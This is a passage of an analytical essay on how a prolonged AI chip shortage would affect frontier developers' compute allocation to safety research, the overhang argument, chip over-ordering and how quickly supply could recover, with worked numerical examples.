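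Amodei's argument also implies that if the models of 2023 were too weak to reveal the dangers of 2026, today's models may be too weak to reveal the dangers of much stronger ones. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes in its main scenario that safety knowledge keeps its full value as models improve. If that knowledge loses value, the later years of a long shortage would be worth less for safety than the early ones.

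### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI smarter than humans. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, based on about six sources, that the team never received anything close to that.

The team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant an equal amount each year or almost nothing until the fourth year. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's actual share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

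Most of the sources said access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, joined a failed attempt to oust Sam Altman as chief executive. One said the problem had existed from the start. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 people. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

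Even if OpenAI had kept its 2023 promise to give safety research 20% of the computing power it had "secured" by then, that amount would have become a small share of its total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025. If "secured" meant chips already in use, the promised amount was at most 1.2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. In a shortage, a fixed amount would shrink much less as a share of a company's total, but the promise would also be harder to honour.

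### How developers divide their chips now

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of Anthropic's compute spending in the 2026 accounts that Gan cites.

The best public figures on safety research come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. In one week of July, safety research used about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). If research and development used 60–70% of Anthropic's compute, safety research used roughly 4% of the total.

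Anthropic describes the 6% figure as conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as compute for the classifiers that screen Claude's use. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of compute is not a measure of its share of effort.

Anthropic's filing for its share sale, which Gan quotes, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. On that description, no chips are reserved for safety research, and any other use could take the chips it uses. Customers bring in money immediately and a better model promises more later, while safety research is weaker on both. Even a famous capability researcher can lose compute, as Noam Shazeer did when Google cut the allocation for one of his teams.

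Shifting compute from customers to safety research would also hurt customers more during a shortage, because in Gan's model each unit taken from them is a bigger loss than the one before. Gan finds that a developer could still cut the risk of catastrophe in the main scenario from 75% to 51% by giving up 11.5% of the value of its services during the takeoff period and spending the compute on safety, mostly at the start. Early safety research helps most because it reduces the danger from everything that follows, so cutting it at the beginning of a shortage would do more harm than cutting it later.

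There are also reasons to expect safety research to keep its chips. At Anthropic, it uses so few that reassigning all of them would give the company's other activities only about 4% more. A cut would be easier to notice than in 2023, too. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor its figures and considers compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

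A planned slowdown could move compute to safety research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that auditors check how companies divide their compute and that companies move much of it out of capability research. In their illustration, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the rest goes to serving customers. A shortage would leave companies with less compute without requiring them to divide it differently.

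A rule protecting safety research would need careful wording to work during a shortage. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants companies to give safety a quarter of their compute by the time models score 205 on an index of capabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. A shortage that delayed stronger models would also delay the commitment. Companies short of chips might also relabel capability work as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capability work for this reason.

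### Which safety research would slow down?

| Kind of work | What it needs | Likely effect of a long shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Almost no chips | Continues at the same speed |
| Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside | A finished model and some compute | Speeds up if the model stays the same |
| Evaluations, which test what a model can and will do | Many runs of a finished model | Each test costs more, but there are fewer new models to test |
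| Training experiments | New training runs, some of them very large | Small ones slow down and the largest may stop |
| AI systems that do safety research | Many copies of a model running for long periods | Slows down |

Theoretical safety research may need time more than anything else. The essay *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the question of whether safe superintelligence requires 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the last, so hiring more people would not speed it up. If it does, a 20-month gap in chip supply would provide 6% to 17% of that time, and a 15-year gap might provide all of it.

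Training experiments are the most exposed to a shortage because they compete directly with capability research for computing power. Suppose researchers think a new training method would stop models from cheating. They can try it on a small model with few chips, but they can't be sure it works on a frontier model until somebody trains one that way. In a severe shortage, a company might train only one frontier model in several years, and it would be reluctant to risk that model on an unproven method.

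Safety research probably depends on chips more than it did a year ago, because AI systems now do more of the work. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. Safety research used about 12% of the compute for research done by AI, twice its share of research compute overall. This suggests that AI assistants account for a larger share of safety researchers' compute than of capability researchers' compute. Safety researchers who use these assistants compete with paying customers for the same chips.

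### If the available chips halved

At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, a complete halt in supply would leave developers with half the compute they had expected after about nine months. The example below compares the speed of research at that point with the speed it would otherwise have had. It makes these assumptions:

- The developer had planned to give 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, as in Gan's scenario.
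- The speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so half the compute gives 71% of the speed.
- A fraction q of safety progress needs no chips. The rest also rises with the square root of the compute it gets.
- Capability research receives any compute that safety research loses.

If safety research has a fraction c of the compute it had expected, its speed is q + (1 − q)√c. Gan sets q at one half, but his formula makes learning depend on safety's share of compute, so halving total compute would not slow safety research if its share stayed the same. The example uses the amount of compute instead, because an experiment needs a certain number of chips regardless of their share of the total.

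| Safety progress that needs no chips (q) | Safety's share stays at 5% | Share cut to 2.5% | Share cut to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 50% | 0% |
| 25% | 78% | 63% | 25% |
| 50% | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| 75% | 93% | 88% | 75% |
| Speed of capability research | 71% | 72% | 74% |

Safety research slows in every case, so it can gain ground only by slowing less than capability research does. If it keeps its share of compute, it gains ground as long as some of its progress needs no chips. If the developer halves that share, more than about 45% of its progress must need no chips, and if the developer cuts off its compute, more than about 74% must. At Gan's value of one half for the portion that needs no chips, safety research would gain slightly even after losing half its share.

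Nobody has measured q. It is probably high for theory and low for training experiments, and it falls as AI systems take over more of the research.

Customer demand could change the result considerably. Suppose the developer served customers with as much compute as it had planned and cut both kinds of research in proportion. Each kind of research would have about 9% of its expected compute. Capability research would fall to 30% of its expected speed, while safety research, with q at one half, would fall only to 65%. But a developer that feared its rivals might protect capability research instead, as the racing developers did in Gan's other model when compute stopped growing.

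Whether scarce compute leaves the world better prepared also depends on how much harder safety becomes as models improve. Suppose, in the race model of Jensen and colleagues, that safety and performance each rise with the square root of the compute used for them. A higher price of compute then makes a disaster less likely only if a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of a safe outcome by more than 1%. If the drop is 1.5%, a developer that halves the compute it uses for each improves those odds by 19%. If the drop is 0.5%, the same cut worsens them by 16%.

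### The pull of efficiency research

A shortage would make any method that gets the same results from fewer chips more valuable. A company that halved the compute needed to answer a question could serve twice as many customers with the machines it had. Safety researchers would also benefit, because their tests and experiments would need less compute.

But efficiency research could also make some safety results obsolete. Developers might build networks that use only a few of their parts for each request, or train models to reason in fewer written words. An interpretability tool made for the old design might not work on the new one, and a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have less text to check. Evaluations would be less affected because testers could run them again. Interpretability would therefore benefit most if developers kept the same model for years instead of redesigning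 it to save chips.

Researchers disagree about how far AI could improve without more chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks limited compute might not slow AI-driven software progress until its late stages. Epoch AI replies that such progress would stall if human or AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If Davidson is right, a shortage might barely slow capability research, and safety research would lose most of its relative advantage.

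Capability researchers with too few chips for their experiments would more often switch to efficiency research than to safety research, because efficiency work uses skills they already have and their employers would profit from it immediately. Some would still choose safety, as the September statement by employees of frontier companies suggests. Even a few dozen recruits could make a large difference to a safety team, since the Superalignment team had only about 25 people when it closed.

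*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If safety research followed the same formula, a rough estimate is that doubling its staff while halving its compute would leave it at 107% of its original speed. If the developer also halved safety's share of compute, leaving the larger team with a quarter of the original amount, the speed would fall to 78%.

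Researchers who wanted to leave for safety organisations outside the companies might struggle to find jobs. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major funders such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. Employees of frontier companies and the OpenAI Foundation also fund safety work, and their wealth is tied to AI too. A brief shortage might make these funders richer by raising the value of companies that already have chips. If a long one caused a crash, they would have less to give, and the organisations they support would still have to rent chips at shortage prices.

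## Would the race speed up again once chips are available?

Some opponents of pausing AI argue that a burst of rapid progress would follow a pause and make up for the lost time. Unused resources, called an overhang, would build up during the pause, and developers would use them all at once when it ended. If a chip shortage had the same effect, AI development could move faster after the shortage than before it, leaving less time for safety research at each step.

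### Where the overhang argument came from

Unused resources can speed up a technology's spread. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman recalls that the World Wide Web spread quickly because homes and offices already had computers, and many had modems.

In AI, the argument was originally about a late breakthrough. Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), which summarises a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, argues that if only the right ideas are missing, computers keep getting cheaper while researchers look for them. Whoever then builds human-level AI can immediately run many copies of it. Sandberg thought this would be dangerous because society would be unprepared and the first developer would have a strong advantage.

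By 2023 people were using the argument to object to pausing AI. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose expects a realistic pause to restrict training but not hardware research, because chips have many other uses. If chip performance per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would be 16 times higher after ten years. Lifting the pause all at once would then cause a sudden jump in capabilities.

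In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman says the overhang argument assumes that the restriction ends suddenly and that progress then catches up with where it would otherwise have been. He expects only partial catch-up, because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and better models bring in money, staff and data for the next. He also says the argument clearly doesn't apply when compute becomes more expensive, as it would in a chip shortage.

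### Unused chips and unused methods

A limit on training lets unused chips pile up, but a supply shock mostly doesn't. The table compares the two after a two-year break, with the starting level set to 1. It assumes that the total computing power of chips normally grows 2.5-fold a year, and that better methods double what developers can get from each chip every year, even during the break.

| After two years | No break | Limit on training | No new chips |
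|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips in place | 6.25 | 6.25 | 1 |
| Results per unit of computing power | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Effective computing power for training | 25 | 25 | 4 |

Developers could make a 25-fold jump as soon as a limit on training ended, but after a supply shock, better methods would give them at most a fourfold jump, and any further gain would have to wait for new chips. The jump would probably be smaller than fourfold, because developers could use many of the new methods during the shortage and would discover fewer with less compute for experiments. It would be largest if serving customers took up so many chips that nobody trained a new frontier model until supply recovered.

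A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* estimates that the overhang from a three-year pause could make the next training run effectively 32,000 times as large, multiplying 64 for better chips, 64 for better methods and 8 for bigger budgets. At the rate Belrose uses, chips would improve only 2.3-fold in those three years.

The essay argues that a pause would reduce investment, hardware research and recruitment together, making a sudden jump in progress afterward unlikely. It considers a jump less surprising if only hardware supply slowed while everything else continued. A chip shortage is closer to that case, since researchers and money could still be available when it ended. But progress would still depend on chips, so it could recover only as fast as chip production did.

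Chips could still pile up in some shortages. If a blockade stopped Taiwan's exports but not its factories, finished chips would accumulate there. If only memory ran short, processors might sit in warehouses until it arrived. In either case, developers could receive several months of production at once.

### Have other technologies caught up after a break?

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for past examples and found no good one. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during that time, and when record-breakers put them in cars, the record rose very fast for two years. It did not quite return to its old trend before progress stopped again.

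Heninger suggests three reasons why catch-up growth is rare: governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people lose interest, and suppliers improve their products more slowly when a major customer stops buying. These explanations apply less well to a chip shortage, which ends without anyone repealing a law and leaves customers eager to buy. However, his search covered cases in which the crucial input could keep improving during the break, whereas chips themselves fall behind when the factories stop.

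### Waiting for a known date

In a complete halt, developers can't stockpile new chips, but they can prepare for supply to return. They can finish buildings, secure electricity and sign contracts for the first deliveries. They can also use small experiments to plan their first large training run. Governments can build factories, store scarce materials and decide in advance which developers should get chips first.

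A known restart date makes such preparation worthwhile. Suppose a developer earns $6 billion more if it is ready when chips return than if it is not. Getting ready takes six months, and both getting ready and staying ready cost $0.3 billion a month. A developer that knows the date starts six months ahead and spends $1.8 billion. Its rivals do the same, so none gains much of an advantage, but a developer that alone stayed unprepared would give up $6 billion to save $1.8 billion.

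Now suppose the shortage is equally likely to end in any month, however long it has lasted, and the average remaining wait is 24 months. Staying ready until the end would cost $7.2 billion on average and gain at most $6 billion, so the developer does better to hold off. The expected wait never gets shorter, so preparing later is no more worthwhile. The developer would prepare only if being ready were worth more than about $9 billion. This threshold is higher than the $7.2 billion cost because the shortage might end before preparations were complete.

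Uncertainty about when chips will be available therefore discourages governments and companies from preparing to compete for an ordinary commercial advantage, but not for a decisive one. A government or company that expected recursive self-improvement to make a small lead permanent would pay to stay ready for years. The Soviet Union gained a similar head start when nuclear testing resumed in 1961 because it was ready to test.

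If chips returned gradually, developers would compete for places in the queue, and they could start long before the factories reopened.

### Phantom orders and the glut of 2023

Buyers who expect a supplier to ration its products have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose two companies each need 100 chips, and a supplier with only 100 divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 100, each gets 50. If one orders 200, it gets 67 and its rival gets 33. If both order 200, each gets 50 again, but the supplier now has orders for 400 chips when its customers need only 200.

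Hau Lee, who studied supply chains at Hewlett-Packard, identified this as one of four causes of the "bullwhip effect" in electronics, according to EMSNow's *Smacked by the Bullwhip Again*. The effect is that changes in demand grow as they pass from shops to distributors to factories.

Customers over-ordered during the last chip shortage, which began with the pandemic and American restrictions on Huawei. In March 2021, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that customers were booking twice and that "actual capacity is larger than demand" (Bloomberg's *US-China tensions worsen chip crunch, TSMC chairman says* (2021)). Just Auto reported that, according to TSMC's data, customers were receiving more chips than they were selling in finished products. Liu sent chips to the customers he thought really needed them.

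The 2021 chip shortage was followed by a glut within two years. World chip revenue grew by 26.3% in 2021 (TechHQ, *Semiconductor revenue to contract for the first time in four years*) but fell by 8.2% in 2023, from $574.1 billion to $526.8 billion (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023; Market Rebounds Late in Year*, 2024). Hutcheson, in *Was the 2021 chip shortage real?*, estimates that chipmakers raised production by a third between 2019 and 2022, and that stocks at the start of 2023 were at least a quarter above healthy levels. Memory was worst affected, with 31 weeks of stock in early 2023 (TechInsights, *DRAM Super-Cycle?*). In December, Gartner (2023) estimated that memory revenue fell by 38.8% that year and forecast a 66.3% rebound in 2024.

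Only some kinds of chips were in surplus. Car chip sales rose 23.7% in 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Samsung's memory revenue fell by nearly half between 2021 and 2023, but Nvidia became the second-largest chip company by revenue, according to Omdia.

Government policy also kept some investment going through the glut. In 2023, sales of chipmaking equipment fell by 27% in Taiwan but rose by 29% in China and 15% in North America. SEMI (2024), the equipment industry's association, credits the CHIPS Act for the North American increase. American export controls gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy equipment while they still could.

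A similar cycle in AI chips would recover little of the time lost in a long halt. Suppose over-ordering eventually left the world with a third more AI chips than normal growth after the restart would have provided. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that would make up for less than four months of a two-year halt. The extra chips would probably also arrive late, because factories built in response to the orders would take years to open.

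AI developers may also find it harder to cancel orders than phone makers did, because many have signed long-term contracts. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* nevertheless describes a risk of double ordering for servers. If a glut developed, AI developers could use the surplus to train larger models or run more agents, as long as they could pay for the electricity. Cheap chips would speed up AI development, even as chipmakers lost money and cut investment.

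### How quickly could supply return?

If factories reopened after a two-year halt and repeated their last full year of production, the stock of AI computing power would grow by 60% in a year, compared with 150% in a normal year. The new chips might be better, because chip designers would have kept working during the halt. At Belrose's rate of improvement, they would be about 1.7 times as good for their price. If that meant the same factories could produce 1.7 times as much computing power, the stock would grow by about 100% in a year, still less than normal.

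Catching up quickly would require much faster growth than before the shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it tripled every year after a two-year halt, it would take about ten years to reach the level that uninterrupted 2.5-fold annual growth would have produced. To catch up in two years, it would have to grow more than sixfold a year. Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time.

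Damaged factories would take longer to resume production than intact ones. A new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to become operational, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that TSMC's advantage reportedly depends partly on its engineers and on knowledge held by a small number of people. If a war killed or scattered these people, other companies would need time to relearn much of what they knew. Specialised suppliers could also go bankrupt while waiting for orders.

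The memory shortage of 2026 shows that high prices don't bring a quick rebound even when no factory has stopped. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of it to last until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). IDC (2026) reports that memory makers are deliberately restraining growth to protect profits, and CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* says the industry fears another collapse. Even so, Counterpoint now expects capacity for ordinary memory and the fast memory in AI chips to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, with the timetable moved forward by more than six months.

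### Faster progress and harder racing

AI progress can catch up with the old trend without passing it. In the earlier example of a 12-month freeze in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that returned at their old top speed had 12 months of development without risk. If they returned at 1.5 times that speed, they would have only 6 months, and they would reach their old path in month 36. Until then, they would be less capable than without the freeze, so the total risk up to that point would still be lower. They would pass the old path and face a greater hazard than before only if they kept up the higher speed.

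A fast restart could still be worse for safety if researchers learn most from the newest models. Stein-Perlman argues that time is most valuable when AI is close to being very dangerous, because researchers then have better models to study and a clearer idea of the problem. A freeze that gave them an extra year with weak models but six fewer months with strong ones might leave them worse off. A supply shock seems less likely to cause this than a training ban that ended suddenly, because chips would return slowly.

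The speed of AI progress says little about whether companies are racing harder. The first models after a shortage could be impressive because they combined several years of new methods, even if developers had become more cautious. Progress could also be slow while every developer raced as hard as its chips allowed. Better evidence would come from what developers did with choices they still had:

| Evidence | Racing harder | Racing as before | Racing less |
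|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute used for capability research | Higher than before the shortage | About the same | Lower, though chips are plentiful |
| Safety testing before release | Shorter for similar risks | About the same | Longer, even when rivals are close |
| Extra payment for early chip delivery | Higher for each month gained | About the same | Lower, despite strong finances |
| Limits agreed during the shortage | Developers break them to get ahead | They expire when chips return | They still hold developers back |

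These comparisons need figures from before the shock. Anthropic's September 2026 measurements provide some, but evaluators would need similar figures from its rivals. They would also have to keep watching after the first year, when developers would still be filling the data centres they had prepared during the wait.
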